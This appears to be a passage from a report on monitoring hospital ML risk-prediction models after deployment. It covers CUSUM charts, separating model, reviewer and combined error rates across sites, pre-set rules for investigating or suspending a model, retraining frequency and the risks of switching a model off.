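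Checking every subgroup at every site each month will cause false alarms. Ten sites with four subgroups each would need 480 checks a year, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 24 alarms even if nothing was wrong. A CUSUM chart helps by adding up the gaps between predictions and outcomes over time and signalling only when the total passes a limit. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) adapts this method to models whose alerts lead to treatment.

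The plan should also measure the errors of the model, the person and the two together separately. To do this, the person must record a judgement on a random sample of cases before seeing the model's score, and the outcome of every case in the sample must be known. Suppose that when the system was introduced, the model was wrong on 10% of these cases, the person on 12% and the two together on 8%.

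| A year later | Model alone | Person alone | Pair | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 15% | 12% | 13% | The model has got worse and reviewers are following it |
| Site B | 10% | 17% | 10% | Reviewers have got worse at judging cases without it |
| Site C | 10% | 12% | 12% | Reviewers are rejecting good advice or accepting bad advice |

Retraining the model might help site A, but it wouldn't solve the problem at B or C. A hospital that tracked only the pair's errors would know that all three sites had got worse, but not why.

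Finally, the organisation should write rules for responding to bad results before the first one arrives. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends one limit that triggers an investigation, another that suspends the system, and a plan for returning to the previous version. It treats retraining as an option once somebody has found the cause. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, adds that a changed model should repeat all the tests it passed before its introduction.

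The right remedy depends on the cause. If a data feed has broken, the engineers should repair it. If only the base rate has changed, the correction given earlier may be enough. If fewer patients fall ill than predicted because doctors are acting on the alerts, the hospital should not change the score. Balcarcel and colleagues therefore recommend recording how often clinicians follow a model's recommendations. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* shows that this is practical. In a pilot of a model that predicts deaths after surgery, the hospital recorded how clinicians responded to the model's output.

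Regular retraining can help, but very frequent retraining may add little. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* replayed six years of emergency department data. The average AUC was 0.875 without retraining, 0.893 with retraining every six months and 0.892 with retraining every three months. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, weekly retraining cut the calibration error to 3.1 percentage points, from 5.2 without retraining. Both studies were simulations, so no doctor acted on the predictions. In a hospital where doctors do act on them, frequent retraining could repeat the 30% and 15% mistake every week.

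Switching a model off also has risks, because staff may have come to depend on it. The organisation should decide in advance who will take over the work and check that they have time for it. If the evidence is unclear and the harm isn't urgent, a hospital could switch the alerts off in randomly chosen wards and compare how patients do there with how they do in the other wards. This would show whether the alerts are helping, even if the calibration figures can't.
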